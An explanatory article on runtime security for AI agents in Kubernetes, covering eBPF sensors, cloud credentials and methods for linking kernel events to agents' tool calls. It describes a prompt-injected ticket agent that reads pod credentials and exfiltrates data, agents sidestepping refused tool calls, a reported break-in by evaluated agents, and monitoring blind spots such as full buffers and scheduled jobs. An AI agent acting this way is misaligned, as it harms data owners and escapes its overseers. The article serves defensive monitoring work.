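# Runtime security for cloud workloads and AI agents with eBPF sensors and cloud logs

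## What runtime security watches, and what AI agents change

Runtime security means detecting and stopping unwanted behaviour in software while it runs. It complements earlier checks, such as code review. In the cloud, it covers workloads, which are programs that run on a provider's machines, usually inside a container or a virtual machine. Security teams monitored ordinary services this way long before AI agents arrived. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop and chooses each step itself. Companies now run agents on the same machines as their other software, with the same kinds of access, but some of the assumptions behind that monitoring fit agents poorly.

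### Containers, pods and the kernel

A container is a running program that the operating system isolates from other programs. It starts from an image, a package of the files the program needs. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes the usual design, in which developers split an application into components with one well-defined function each and run every component in its own container. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes and the network.

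Kubernetes is a widely used orchestrator, software that decides which machine runs each container and replaces containers that fail. It manages containers in pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as a group of one or more containers with shared storage and a shared network address. Most pods hold just one container. Kubernetes routinely deletes and replaces pods, so an investigator who arrives late may find nothing left to examine.

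A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without help, but to open a file or start another program it has to ask the kernel, through a request named a system call. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred. The most relevant here are `execve`, which runs a program; `openat`, which opens a file; `connect`, which opens a network connection; and `read` and `write`, which move data. Since the containers on a machine share one kernel, a sensor inside that kernel can record the system calls of every pod there. Sensors usually do this with eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel.

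### The cloud's interfaces and a pod's credentials

Some consequential actions happen on machines the customer can't watch. Cloud providers offer storage, databases and computing through APIs, interfaces that programs call over the network. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes two kinds of interface. Customers use the management interface, or control plane, to create, change and delete resources such as storage buckets. Programs then use those resources through the data interface, or data plane, for instance to read and write objects in a bucket. A call to either interface appears on the pod's machine as another encrypted connection. The provider's cloud audit log can record the call itself, including the caller, time and result.

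Programs have to sign their requests to AWS with credentials, and a pod normally receives credentials automatically. Each pod has a service account, a non-human identity in the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, Kubernetes places a short-lived token for that account in a file inside the pod unless the operator turns this off. By default the account can do very little in the cluster, and operators add permissions as the workload needs them.

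Access to the cloud takes a few more steps, which AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* sets out for Amazon's managed Kubernetes:

- The cluster adds a second token file to the pod, valid for 24 hours, and tells programs in the pod where to find it and which local address to contact.
- A helper program on the machine obtains temporary cloud credentials from AWS. (Amazon calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.)
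- Amazon's programming library, running inside the container, contacts the helper, picks up the credentials and signs requests with them.

These credentials identify the pod's account rather than a particular program inside the pod, so a command that an AI agent starts there normally has the same authority as the agent.

### From a tool call to a system call

An agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the software that calls the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model over the network. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in structured text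 for the harness to run a named tool with given arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool is `shell` and the argument is `cat README.md`, a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic, whose Claude Code works in the same way, illustrates the loop with a request to fix failing tests. The model issues a call to run the tests, and three fail. It then issues calls to read two files, edit one and rerun the tests, and reports back once they pass. The sequence isn't written in advance, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Bolin says a single user message could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

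The model's text has no effect on the machine until the harness acts on it. To run `cat README.md`, the harness requests a new process from the kernel, and `execve` loads the program `cat` into it. `cat` opens the file with `openat`, passes the contents back through `read` and `write`, and exits. The harness then adds the output to the prompt and sends it to the model. One line of structured text has led to a new process, a file access and network traffic, all of which went through the kernel.

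Other tool calls start many more programs. If the command runs a script, the script can start programs that start more programs, and none of these appears as a separate tool call. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, describes an agent running a script that it wrote earlier and that commits code to a repository. A check on tool calls detects the request to run the script but not the commit. The processes still belong to the harness's process tree, the set of all processes that it started directly or indirectly. Some tools leave hardly any local trace. When Codex uses the web search that OpenAI's service provides, for example, the local kernel handles only the exchange with that service.

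### The support-ticket agent

A software company might run an agent in a Kubernetes pod to summarise support tickets. The agent's harness lets it fetch tickets, run shell commands and save summaries. The pod's account is allowed to read a storage bucket that holds both customers' attachments and other company files.

1. The harness gives the model its task, to summarise the day's new tickets.
2. The model requests a ticket, and the harness appends the ticket's text to the prompt. An outsider wrote this ticket and hid instructions to the model in it.
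3. The model follows the instructions and requests a tool call that opens the pod's credential file.
4. A further tool call connects to an address outside the company and sends data there.
5. The agent calls the cloud's storage API with the pod's credentials and reads objects that no summary needs.

Step 2 is a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material the agent reads. This is possible because the ticket ends up in the same prompt as the operator's instructions. Codex gives each part of a prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but a model is not guaranteed to follow that ranking.

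Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged a similar scenario in *AgentSight* to test a monitoring system. They told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. This single staged attack doesn't show how often agents fall for such prompts, but it shows how text on a web page can lead to data leaving the machine without anyone exploiting a flaw in the software.

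### Four sources of unwanted behaviour

A prompt-injected agent is the case just described. An outsider steers it through text, and it acts with privileges its operator had good reasons to give it.

An agent can also cause harm by mistake, without an adversary. Zheng and colleagues list planning errors and the side effects of tools and scripts, along with injection, among the reasons agents break their rules. The ticket agent might mistake a folder of attachments for temporary files and delete it. Some mistakes only waste money. In another *AgentSight* test, a research agent called a web search with the wrong arguments, got an error and kept repeating the same call.

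An agent can also understand a request correctly but exceed its authority to complete it. According to Anthropic, when a harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Users usually want the agent to keep trying. But if the ticket agent isn't allowed to fetch an attachment with its ordinary tool, it might open the credential file to get the attachment another way. This would repeat step 3 even though no ticket contained hidden instructions.

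Finally, someone else's agent may attack the workload from outside, whether or not the victim runs any AI. How an incident is classified can depend on which organization is classifying it. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They were outside attackers to Hugging Face, but to OpenAI they were its own agents acting out of bounds.

A filter that searches tickets for hidden instructions can help against injection but does nothing about the other three. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* argues for asking both how to keep an agent from being misled and how far it can reach if it does something unintended. Tigera sells a product for securing agents, so it has an interest in the second question, but the question is sound because its answer does not depend on why the agent misbehaved.

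### Why review bounds a service better than an agent

For an ordinary service, much of the security work can happen before it starts. Developers build an image, testers try it out, a security team approves it and someone signs it. Deployment copies the image without changing it. As Chandramouli and colleagues explain in their bulletin, operators update a running container by destroying it and starting another from a new image. The image should contain only the executables and libraries the component needs, so a reviewer can predict fairly exactly what the component will do. The bulletin even recommends a list of permitted system calls for each container, based on the type of application.

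The ticket agent's image could pass all of these checks and stay unchanged, and the agent could still go through steps 3 to 5. The image contains the harness and the tools, but what the harness does with them depends on text that arrives later, some of it from strangers. In *AgentSight*, Zheng and colleagues compare the agent's intent to source code that is created only at run time, so no analysis of the program beforehand can read it. In their example, an instruction to find and fix a bug in a login module may lead the agent to read files, start a compiler and run tests, though the instruction names none of these actions.

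Agents and reviewed services differ only in degree. Reviewed services also have flaws, and an attacker who exploits one can make a service start programs that its developers never intended. Runtime security developed in response to that problem. Review also helps with agents. If the agent's account can't access the storage bucket, step 5 is impossible whatever the ticket contains, and a harness that can only fetch tickets and save summaries behaves almost like an ordinary service. The ticket agent is so hard to bound because it has a shell, which many agents need to be useful.

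### The semantic gap

A monitor can watch an agent's text or its system calls, but either view alone can mislead. The semantic gap is the distance between what an agent is trying to do and the low-level events that a sensor records. *AgentSight* gives the example of an agent that is asked to tidy up code but plants a backdoor after reading a malicious web page. A monitor in the harness records that a script ran successfully, and one in the kernel records that a shell wrote to a file. Both records are correct, but they would look the same if the agent had only tidied up the code.

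Step 3 is a clear example of this problem. The AWS SDK opens the pod's token file whenever it fetches cloud credentials, so an `openat` on that file is routine in a healthy pod. Judging whether the call is suspicious requires knowing which process opened the file, what it did next and what the agent was supposed to be working on.

*ActPlane* uses the same term for a related difficulty, the distance between a rule in plain language and the system events that would break it. Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects write for coding agents and picked out 1,127 rules that could be checked from files or system events. Only 26.4 per cent spelled out every command and path involved. A colleague would understand "Run the full test suite before committing", but a program in the kernel can't check that rule until someone specifies which command runs the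 tests. These figures may not carry over to agents that read tickets, because they come from coding projects and language models did most of the labelling, with people checking a sample of 100 statements. Still, anyone writing fixed rules for the ticket agent would soon have to define "objects that no summary needs".

### Detection and enforcement

Detection means recognising and reporting an unwanted action, while enforcement means blocking, stopping or undoing it. An eBPF program can do some of both. Tigera recommends moving an agent gradually from observation to alerts to enforcement.

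Detection on its own can come too late. In a 2026 interview for Techzine's *Runtime security becomes critical as AI accelerates threats*, Conor Sherman of Sysdig, a runtime security vendor, cited his company's finding that attackers had taken over entire cloud accounts in as little as eight minutes. An engineer who has to wake up and read an alert will often be too slow to stop such an attack. The ticket example leaves even less time, because the data can't be brought back once step 4 has sent it.

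Enforcement has to act earlier than detection and with less information. A detector can wait for steps 4 and 5 before it raises an alarm about step 3, but a control meant to keep the credential file closed must allow or block the `openat` call as it happens, when the event may still be routine. Errors in enforcement also do more harm, because wrongly blocking the call breaks the pod's access to its own storage, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

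A refusal also becomes input to the agent's loop. The harness can give the model a reason when it refuses a tool call, but when the kernel refuses a system call, the program usually gets only an error code. *ActPlane* points out that this code doesn't identify the rule that applied or explain how to comply with it. The model may treat the error as a technical fault and try another way to do the same thing, so blocking one route to the credential file does little to protect it while others stay open.

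## How an eBPF sensor collects events from the kernel

An eBPF sensor has two parts. Small eBPF programs run inside the kernel at chosen points, called hooks, and record what happens there. An ordinary process outside the kernel loads these programs, reads their records and sends them on for storage or analysis. When the ticket agent opens its credential file, a program attached to the kernel's file-opening code records which process opened which file, and the sensor's process outside the kernel adds the name of the pod.

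*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared eBPF with other ways to collect such events on Linux. The `ptrace` interface, which debuggers use, is slow because it interrupts the watched process at every system call, and it misses network packets. A kernel module, an add-on that runs as part of the kernel, can record as much as eBPF, but a faulty module can crash the machine and every kernel version needs its own build. Linux's built-in audit system is safe but performs poorly under a sustained high rate of events. The study rated only eBPF as good on all three of efficiency, visibility and safety.

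### From a packet filter to eBPF

In 1992 Steven McCanne and Van Jacobson of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory wrote the Berkeley Packet Filter, or BPF, for programs that capture network traffic. Such a program usually needs only a few packets, for instance those that open a connection. Before BPF, the kernel had to copy packets that the program would then discard. With BPF, the program could give the kernel a short filter to run on each packet, and the kernel copied only the matching packets to the program.

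Linux developers first used the BPF packet filter for something other than networking in 2012, when they let programs restrict their own system calls with it. eBPF, the "extended" version by Alexei Starovoitov and Daniel Borkmann, followed in Linux 3.18 in December 2014. Linux now translates old BPF filters into eBPF before running them. eBPF is usually described as BPF's successor, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi et al., 2024) says that the old filter did not influence the new design and that the developers kept the name only because people knew it. Sensors became practical once eBPF programs could attach to kernel functions (2015) and to the kernel's security checks (2020).

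### From source code to a running program

An eBPF program goes through five steps before it records anything:

1. A developer writes the program, usually in C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, which is code for a simple abstract machine with eleven registers.
2. The sensor's ordinary process submits the bytecode to the kernel through a system call named `bpf`.
3. The verifier, a checker inside the kernel, examines the bytecode and rejects it if it can't establish that the program is safe.
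4. A second compiler in the kernel translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions, mostly one for one, so the program runs almost as fast as the kernel's own code.
5. The sensor's process attaches the program to a hook. From then on, the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that hook.

None of this needs a restart or a change to the agent's image. By default, only a privileged user can load eBPF programs, so a sensor runs with high privileges on every machine it monitors.

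The kernel keeps a program attached only while something holds a reference to it, so if the sensor's process crashes, the kernel normally removes its programs. A developer can prevent this by pinning the programs, which stores the references in a special file system. Pinned programs keep running after a crash, but nothing reads their records until the process restarts.

### What the verifier checks, and what it costs

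A bug in kernel code can bring down the whole machine and every pod on it, so the verifier has to rule out dangerous behaviour before the program runs. It first maps the possible routes through the program and rejects unreachable instructions and loops that might never end. It then simulates each route, instruction by instruction, and tracks whether each register holds a number or a memory address and which values a number could have. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives the example of a branch taken only if a number is greater than 8. Inside that branch, the verifier treats the number as at least 9. If a program uses a number to pick an entry from a table of ten, the verifier needs to find an earlier comparison that keeps the number within the table.

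The number of possible paths through a program grows quickly with each branch, so the verifier skips the rest of a path if it has already approved the same instruction under conditions that cover the current ones.

If the verifier has no bugs, a program it accepts can't access memory outside its permitted areas, leak kernel addresses to ordinary programs, exit while holding a lock or run forever. These guarantees protect the kernel, but a sensor program that reads the wrong argument and reports the wrong file name can still pass every check.

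This safety comes with tight limits on what programs can do. An eBPF program has 512 bytes of stack, the scratch memory for its local variables, while a single file path on Linux can take up 4,096. Until Linux 5.3 the verifier rejected all loops, and it still accepts only those it can prove will end. It also rejects a program if checking it means examining more than a million instructions. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* says that the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. Because of these limits, sensors do little more in the kernel than select and copy data, and leave complicated analysis to the ordinary process.

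### Maps

An eBPF program runs once per event, and its stack is discarded when it ends. It stores any data needed later in a map, a table in kernel memory that both eBPF programs and the sensor's ordinary process can read and write. *BRF* (2023), a paper on a tool for finding bugs in eBPF, counted 29 types of map in Linux 5.15.

Sensors need maps partly because the details of one action often become available at different times. A program that runs at the start of an `openat` call can read the file name but not the result, and by the end of the call the name may no longer be available. So the first program stores the name in a map under the caller's thread ID. A second program, which runs at the end of the call, uses that ID to look up the name, adds the result and deletes the map entry. The sensor's ordinary process also uses maps, for example to tell the eBPF programs which containers to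 watch.

### Hooks: what each one sees

Sensor developers can choose from several kinds of hook. The table lists the first kernel version that supports each kind, using data from Houssel and colleagues for all but the network hooks.

| Hook | What a program sees there | Stability across kernels | First available in Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | Markers that kernel developers placed in the code, including the entry and exit of system calls | Moderate, without a guarantee | 4.7 |
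| kprobe | The entry or return of nearly any kernel function | Low | 4.1 |
| fentry and fexit | Much the same kernel functions as a kprobe, at lower cost | Low | 5.5 |
| uprobe | The entry or return of a function in an ordinary program or library | Depends on the version of that program | 4.3 |
| Security-module hook | The kernel's access checks on files, connections and other objects | Higher than for kernel functions | 5.7 |
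| Network hook | Packets, at the network driver or further along | High | 4.1 for traffic control |

A system call tracepoint records what a process requested, which may not be what happened. The kernel can still refuse the request, and the file name is still in the calling program's memory, so the kernel may end up using a different one. Linux runs security-module hooks later, when it checks whether a process may have access, after copying the arguments into kernel memory. An eBPF program that comes last in the chain of checks runs only for actions that all the others have allowed. The same hooks can also be used to refuse an action.

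In Houssel and colleagues' test of file creation, a benchmark created 50,000 files and reopened each one for reading. To find the 50,000 creations, programs attached to the system calls ran 200,000 times, once on entry and once on exit for each of the 100,000 opens. The program attached to the security hook ran 50,000 times. But a program on a security hook can't tell which system call led to the check, since several calls may trigger the same one. Some ways of moving data between processes also had no security hook in Linux 4.3, according to earlier research, and kernel developers have since filled only part of that gap.

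Network hooks have the opposite limitation to kprobes and tracepoints. They show every packet, but a packet doesn't identify the process that sent it.

### Stability across kernel versions

Tracepoints can change or disappear between kernel releases. *Revealing the Unstable Foundations of eBPF-Based Kernel Extensions* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 versions of the Ubuntu kernel from eight years and found that up to 5 per cent of tracepoints disappeared, and up to 16 per cent changed, between one long-term release and the next. These measurements support the kernel's *BPF Design Q&A*, which states that tracepoints are not part of the stable interface, although Houssel and colleagues call them stable. System calls are safer to rely on, because ordinary programs depend on them and kernel developers try hard not to break those programs.

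kprobes have a further problem. To speed up the kernel, a compiler may copy a short function's code into the places that use it, which is called inlining. This leaves a kprobe with nothing to attach to. Zhong and colleagues found 36 per cent of kernel functions fully inlined, in which case the sensor at least gets an error on attachment. The compiler had inlined another 11 per cent in some places only. A kprobe attaches to such a function without complaint, records some of the calls and misses the rest.

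Repairs can be slow. The disk activity monitor biotop stopped working when kernel developers marked two functions for inlining. Its developers tried to attach it to two neighbouring functions, but the compiler had inlined one of those as well. The final fix came two years after the original change and works only on newer kernels.

Developers handle part of this with CO-RE ("compile once, run everywhere"). The kernel comes with a compact description of its data structures, and the loader uses it to correct the positions of fields that have moved. But CO-RE does not handle tracepoints whose names or arguments have changed, according to *uringscope* (2026), which presents a monitor for one of Linux's input and output interfaces. The monitor therefore includes alternative programs for different kernels, and its developers test it on six kernels every night.

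Zhong and colleagues checked 53 real eBPF programs against their collection of kernels and found mismatches in 83 per cent of the programs. An operator doesn't run all those kernels, so the risk on any one machine is lower than that figure suggests. Silent failures should worry a security team most, because a pod looks quiet when the sensor misses its events. After a kernel upgrade, it makes sense to open a harmless test file in a pod and check that the event arrives.

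### The ticket agent's file read and connection

In step 3 of the example, the model might request a shell command that prints the credential file with `cat`. In step 4, another command starts a program that connects to the outside address. A sensor might produce the following two events, shown with invented values.

| Field | Credential file | Outside connection |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07.118 | 10:42:31.902 |
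| Action | File open, read-only | TCP connection attempt |
| Process ID | 48213 | 48260 |
| Program | `cat` | `curl` |
| User ID | 1000 | 1000 |
| Cgroup ID | 9127 | 9127 |
| Object | Path of the token file | From 10.0.3.17, port 51544, to 203.0.113.20, port 443 |
| Result | Success | Connection started |
| Pod (added outside the kernel) | ticket-agent | ticket-agent |

For the connection, a sensor could attach to `tcp_v4_connect`, the kernel function that opens outgoing TCP connections over IPv4. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) uses this hook to map which services connect to each other, and records the two addresses and ports, the process and the time in nanoseconds. The program runs once per connection rather than once per packet. This produces fewer events, but a short greeting and an upload of the whole customer database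 would each produce one event of the same form.

Neither event includes content. The first shows that `cat` opened the file, but not what it did with the token. The second has a numerical address, which the sensor must match to a domain name by other means. The data on the connection is probably encrypted, but a uprobe on the encryption library can read it before encryption. The call to the storage API in step 5 would look much like step 4, except that the address belongs to the cloud provider.

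The kernel has no record of pods, so the sensor has to get the pod's name from elsewhere. Linux sorts processes into control groups, or cgroups, to limit their memory and processor time, and the common container systems give each container its own cgroup. The eBPF program copies the cgroup's number into the event. The ordinary process then finds the matching container and uses Kubernetes to look up its pod. It should keep the results for a while, because a pod can disappear before anyone looks up its name.

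### Filtering by container and by process tree

Most events on a busy machine have nothing to do with the agent, and a sensor can discard them at different stages. Since Linux 6.0, it can attach a program at a security hook to a single cgroup, so that the program never runs for other containers. At other hooks, the program runs for every event, compares the cgroup's ID with a list in a map and stops if it finds no match. The sensor can also pass every event to its process outside the kernel and filter there. Houssel and colleagues tested all three methods with two identical containers, only one of which they wanted to trace. Attaching to the cgroup used the least processor time, while filtering outside the kernel doubled the number of records.

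A sensor can't always identify an agent's events by container. If an engineer opens a shell in the agent's container to investigate a problem, the engineer's commands have the same cgroup number as the agent's. On a developer's laptop, the agent may not run in a container. In these cases, the sensor can follow the harness's process tree instead.

To record only the agent's activity, the sensor first puts the harness's process ID in a map. When a process starts another, an eBPF program adds the child to the map if the parent is already there. Another program removes each process when it exits, because Linux reuses process IDs. The programs at the file and network hooks look up the current process and do nothing if it isn't in the map. If the agent runs a script that starts a second script that starts `curl`, all three are in the map by the time `curl` connects.

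The sensor needs to make the child's entry when the child process is created, because Linux assigns the child a new parent if the original parent exits first. A sensor that tried to reconstruct the child's ancestry later could lose its connection to the harness.

Tracking a process tree can also miss activity. A sensor that starts after the harness has to find the harness's existing child processes first. The map has a fixed capacity, and if it fills up, the sensor doesn't watch new processes. If the agent sends work to a service that is already running, such as a query to a database, the work happens in the service's process tree instead of the agent's.

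### What happens when the buffer fills

eBPF programs pass their records to the ordinary process through a buffer of fixed size. Older sensors use a separate buffer for each processor core. This wastes memory, and events from different cores can arrive in the wrong order, so that a process might seem to exit before it started. Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer* describes a newer design in which all cores share one buffer. An eBPF program reserves space, writes its record there and then marks it as complete. The reader receives the records in the order in which the programs reserved their space.

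If events arrive faster than the ordinary process reads them, the buffer fills up. The next attempt to reserve space then fails immediately, because waiting would hold up the process whose action triggered the program. The new event is lost, while older ones stay in the queue. Because the whole machine shares the buffer, a large software build in a neighbouring pod could fill it just before the ticket agent makes its outside connection, and the sensor would have no record of step 4. A program that refuses actions at a security hook avoids this problem because it decides immediately, without using the buffer.

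Sensors can lose many events under heavy load. Houssel and colleagues ran benchmarks with a known number of events, such as 50,000 new processes, and counted how many reached the log. Four research systems that build a graph of how processes and files affect each other lost between 90 and 100 per cent in most tests. A fifth research system, eAudit, lost nothing while monitoring 81 system calls. It writes compact records, gives some system calls priority and doesn't build the graph. The study also reports considerable losses for general-purpose sensors that monitor many system calls.

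These tests ran at full speed, whereas a ticket agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, so its normal event losses should be far lower. However, an agent's events tend to come in bursts because a single tool call can start a build or search thousands of files.

Operators can enlarge the buffer, filter earlier or give important events, such as process starts, their own buffer. The sensor should still count and report failed reservations. Otherwise an analyst can't tell whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened or that the buffer was full.

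### Falco, Tetragon and Tracee

Falco, Tetragon and Tracee are open-source eBPF security sensors that can all record the file read and the connection in the example. They differ in where they attach and how much they leave the operator to decide.

Falco checks a stream of events, mainly system calls, against a set of rules. It shares its collection code with Sysdig, a troubleshooting tool. Houssel and colleagues found that Sysdig records system calls and some other kernel events, and picks out individual containers only after the events have left the kernel. They counted 41 system calls in Falco's attack detection rules, including `openat`, `connect` and `execve`.

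Tracee has predefined events for security, networking and the system in general. Its attack rules refer to only 19 system calls, again including those three, but it also draws on security hooks, tracepoints and kernel functions, so the low number doesn't mean that it collects less. Tracee can filter inside the kernel by process, program, container, pod or user, so an operator could exclude events from outside the ticket agent's pod before they enter the buffer.

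With Tetragon, operators write their own policies, which name the points to watch and can also block actions. Tetragon turns each policy into eBPF programs at security hooks, tracepoints, kernel functions or functions in ordinary programs. It can filter by a function's arguments inside the kernel, so a policy could record opens of the credential file and ignore all other files. This keeps the number of events small, but an operator who names an internal kernel function has to check after each kernel upgrade that the function still exists and still does the same thing.

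## Linking kernel events to an agent's prompts and tool calls

An eBPF sensor can record that `cat` opened the ticket agent's credential file at 10:42:07 and that `curl` connected to an outside address 24 seconds later. An analyst also needs to know which model response led to each event, and what the model had read before it wrote that response. The kernel records neither. The harness's log contains the prompts and responses but omits much of what then happened on the machine. To investigate the incident, the analyst has to join the sensor's events to the harness's log, and a careless join can lead them to attribute the events to the wrong ticket or even the wrong agent.

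### Two incomplete records

Developers usually follow an agent's work through an application trace, a log written by the harness or a library inside it. The trace contains prompts, responses and tool calls, so it shows what the agent set out to do, but it includes only what the developers' code records. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, describes this limit in Prempti, a Falco-based tool that checks coding agents' tool calls. Prempti receives the commands that compile and start a program, but it doesn't track what the program does once it is running. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel sensor for that.

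A tool call in the agent's trace doesn't prove that anything happened, because the harness may have refused it or the command may have failed. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), which combines agent traces with kernel events, therefore treats declared tool calls and observed processes as separate evidence and marks any link between a command and a process as an inference.

Kernel events record what a process did, but not why. Several agents on one machine may all use `curl`, and the process ID in a connection event doesn't identify the task that led to the connection. A sub-agent, which an agent starts to handle part of its task, may even share a process with its parent.

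The two records also differ in size. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, Sysdig found about seven processes in the kernel for every action that an agent wrote in its log. The figure comes from Sysdig's own product launch announcement, which doesn't explain how Sysdig counted. A ratio well above one is plausible, though, since one shell command can start a whole build. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, argues in the same article that a mismatch between what an agent reports and what it does is itself a detection. That works only if a tool has already matched each report to its processes, because otherwise about six of every seven processes would look like unreported actions.

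### Reading model traffic before encryption

AgentSight, the monitoring system that Zheng and colleagues tested with a staged prompt injection, takes the model's text from the encryption library rather than the harness's log. The harness communicates with the model service over TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, so captured packets would contain only scrambled data. But the harness has to pass the plain text to a library for encryption. With OpenSSL, a widely used library, it calls `SSL_write` to send data and `SSL_read` to receive it. A uprobe at each function copies the text. Developers don't have to change the harness or send its traffic through a proxy, and the method also works with closed-source agents.

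Model services stream their answers, so the text arrives in pieces, which AgentSight reassembles in an ordinary process outside the kernel. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that also has to recognise model traffic inside the kernel, where an eBPF program has very little working memory. The system searches for keywords that appear near the start of messages in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and leaves decompression and reassembly to a process outside the kernel.

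The technique is now available outside research prototypes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, includes it in the first stable release of its eBPF tool. The tool can trace calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock without changes to the application.

The same probes can capture what an agent sends to other servers. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) reads an agent's outgoing requests this way to assess their content before they leave the machine. In step 4 of the ticket example, such a probe could record the data `curl` sent as well as the address, if it covers the library `curl` uses. These recordings may contain customers' data and credentials, so they need protection too.

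### When the plain text is out of reach

A uprobe needs the exact position of a function inside a file. That position is easy to find if the harness uses the system's shared copy of OpenSSL. But according to AgentSight's documentation, Claude Code and Node.js programs have an encryption library built into their own program files. AgentSight searches the file automatically when it starts the agent itself. If it attaches to a Claude Code process that is already running, the operator has to supply the file's location.

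Some programming languages have their own encryption libraries. Gopalakrishna's prototype uses two kernel programs to cover shared OpenSSL, built-in OpenSSL and Go's own library. A harness that uses a different library needs another probe.

Even a successful capture may produce nothing useful. The AgentSight documentation gives the example of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's encryption functions are hard to find because the program file containing them has no function names, and Cursor sends its messages in a compact binary format that AgentSight doesn't recognise as model traffic. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor saves on the machine.

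Those files are also an application trace, and their weakness is that the agent's own software writes them and may be able to change them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found that few reported protection against tampering.

Long messages can also arrive incomplete. AgentLoupe captures about 128 KiB of each record and flags anything it cuts. If the harness runs on a provider's machine, the customer's sensor has no library to attach to. Wong and Chen note the same limit for remote tools, where a local sensor can record the call to a tool server but not what the server does with it.

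### Joining events by ancestry, time and arguments

AgentSight uses three signals to decide which model response led to a kernel event:

- Ancestry: it keeps only events from the harness's process tree.
- Time: it looks for events shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: it compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of the system calls that follow.

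Suppose the response that requests `cat` with the path of the credential file arrives at 10:42:06.940. A process descended from the harness opens that path 178 milliseconds later, at 10:42:07.118. All three signals agree, so an accidental match is unlikely. The same goes for the connection if the model's response includes the outside address just before `curl` contacts it.

The signals can also disagree. For example, the model might write a script that collects files for a minute before connecting to an address, and then request a tool call that runs it. The connection still comes from the harness's process tree, but it falls outside the time window, and the address appears only in the earlier response that contained the script. Zheng and colleagues say that the three signals together establish cause and effect "definitively", but they give no rule for cases like this one. If the harness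 runs two tool calls at once, ancestry and time match both calls, and only the arguments can distinguish them.

Wong and Chen consider it unsafe to join the records by time alone, and argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown". Their program looks for processes that match a declared command, by default for up to three seconds. It stops sooner if the tool call finishes or the agent declares its next command. The program makes a link only if exactly one process matches.

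Wong and Chen tested this rule with artificial event streams. When several processes fitted a tool call, the program made no link, as intended, while a variant that always chose the nearest process made false links. But when they removed the true process and left one lookalike, the program could link the tool call to the lookalike. A single match is therefore weak evidence if the sensor may have missed events.

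A collector that checks for new processes at intervals, as Wong and Chen's does, can easily miss a short-lived one. When theirs checked every 20 milliseconds, it caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs. It never caught the process when it checked every 500 milliseconds. An eBPF sensor avoids this blind spot because its hook runs at every process start, but if its buffer fills up, it can still lose the record of the true process and keep a lookalike's.

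### A second model judges the trace

Once AgentSight has joined the events, it writes them to a log and prompts a second language model to assess them as a security analyst would. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. Because this analysis takes time and money, it runs in the background, where it can raise an alarm without delaying the agent's actions.

In the staged injection through a web page, AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated the trace as an attack with high confidence. Its explanation was that the agent's actions didn't fit the stated goal of building a software project.

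This is one of three case studies by Zheng and colleagues. In another, the second model identified why a research agent kept repeating a failed web search. In the third, AgentSight monitored six coding agents working on the same project and collected 3,153 merged events, which showed agents waiting for files that others had locked. These cases show that the method can work, but they include no rates of correct links, missed attacks or false alarms, and no test of whether injected text in the trace can mislead the second model too.

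Even a correct link doesn't show whether an action was justified. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what influenced an action and what justifies it, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. In the ticket example, a link from the malicious ticket to `cat` explains why the agent opened the credential file, but not whether the job of summarising tickets gave it any reason to do so.

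### A job that runs hours later

Many machines have a scheduler, a background process that starts programs at set times. An agent might write a script, schedule it to run every hour, and finish its work. The script's parent process is then the scheduler, which was running before the agent started, so the script runs outside the harness's process tree. When the script connects to an outside address, AgentSight discards the event before comparing any arguments.

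Recording the whole machine wouldn't solve the problem, because the model's response is an hour old and the window lasts half a second at most. Extending the window to a day would make every process that ran on the machine that day a candidate.

The file still connects the two events, and AgentLoupe uses that connection. When a process sends a new, independent prompt to a model, an eBPF program gives the interaction a number, the `chain_id`, and labels the sending thread with it. Other eBPF programs then copy the label at certain events.

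| Event | Label goes from | Label goes to |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts another process or a thread | Parent | Child |
| A process writes to a file | Process | File |
| A process opens a file | File | Process |
| A process executes a file | File | Process |
| A process connects or sends a message | Process | Socket, the kernel's endpoint of a connection |
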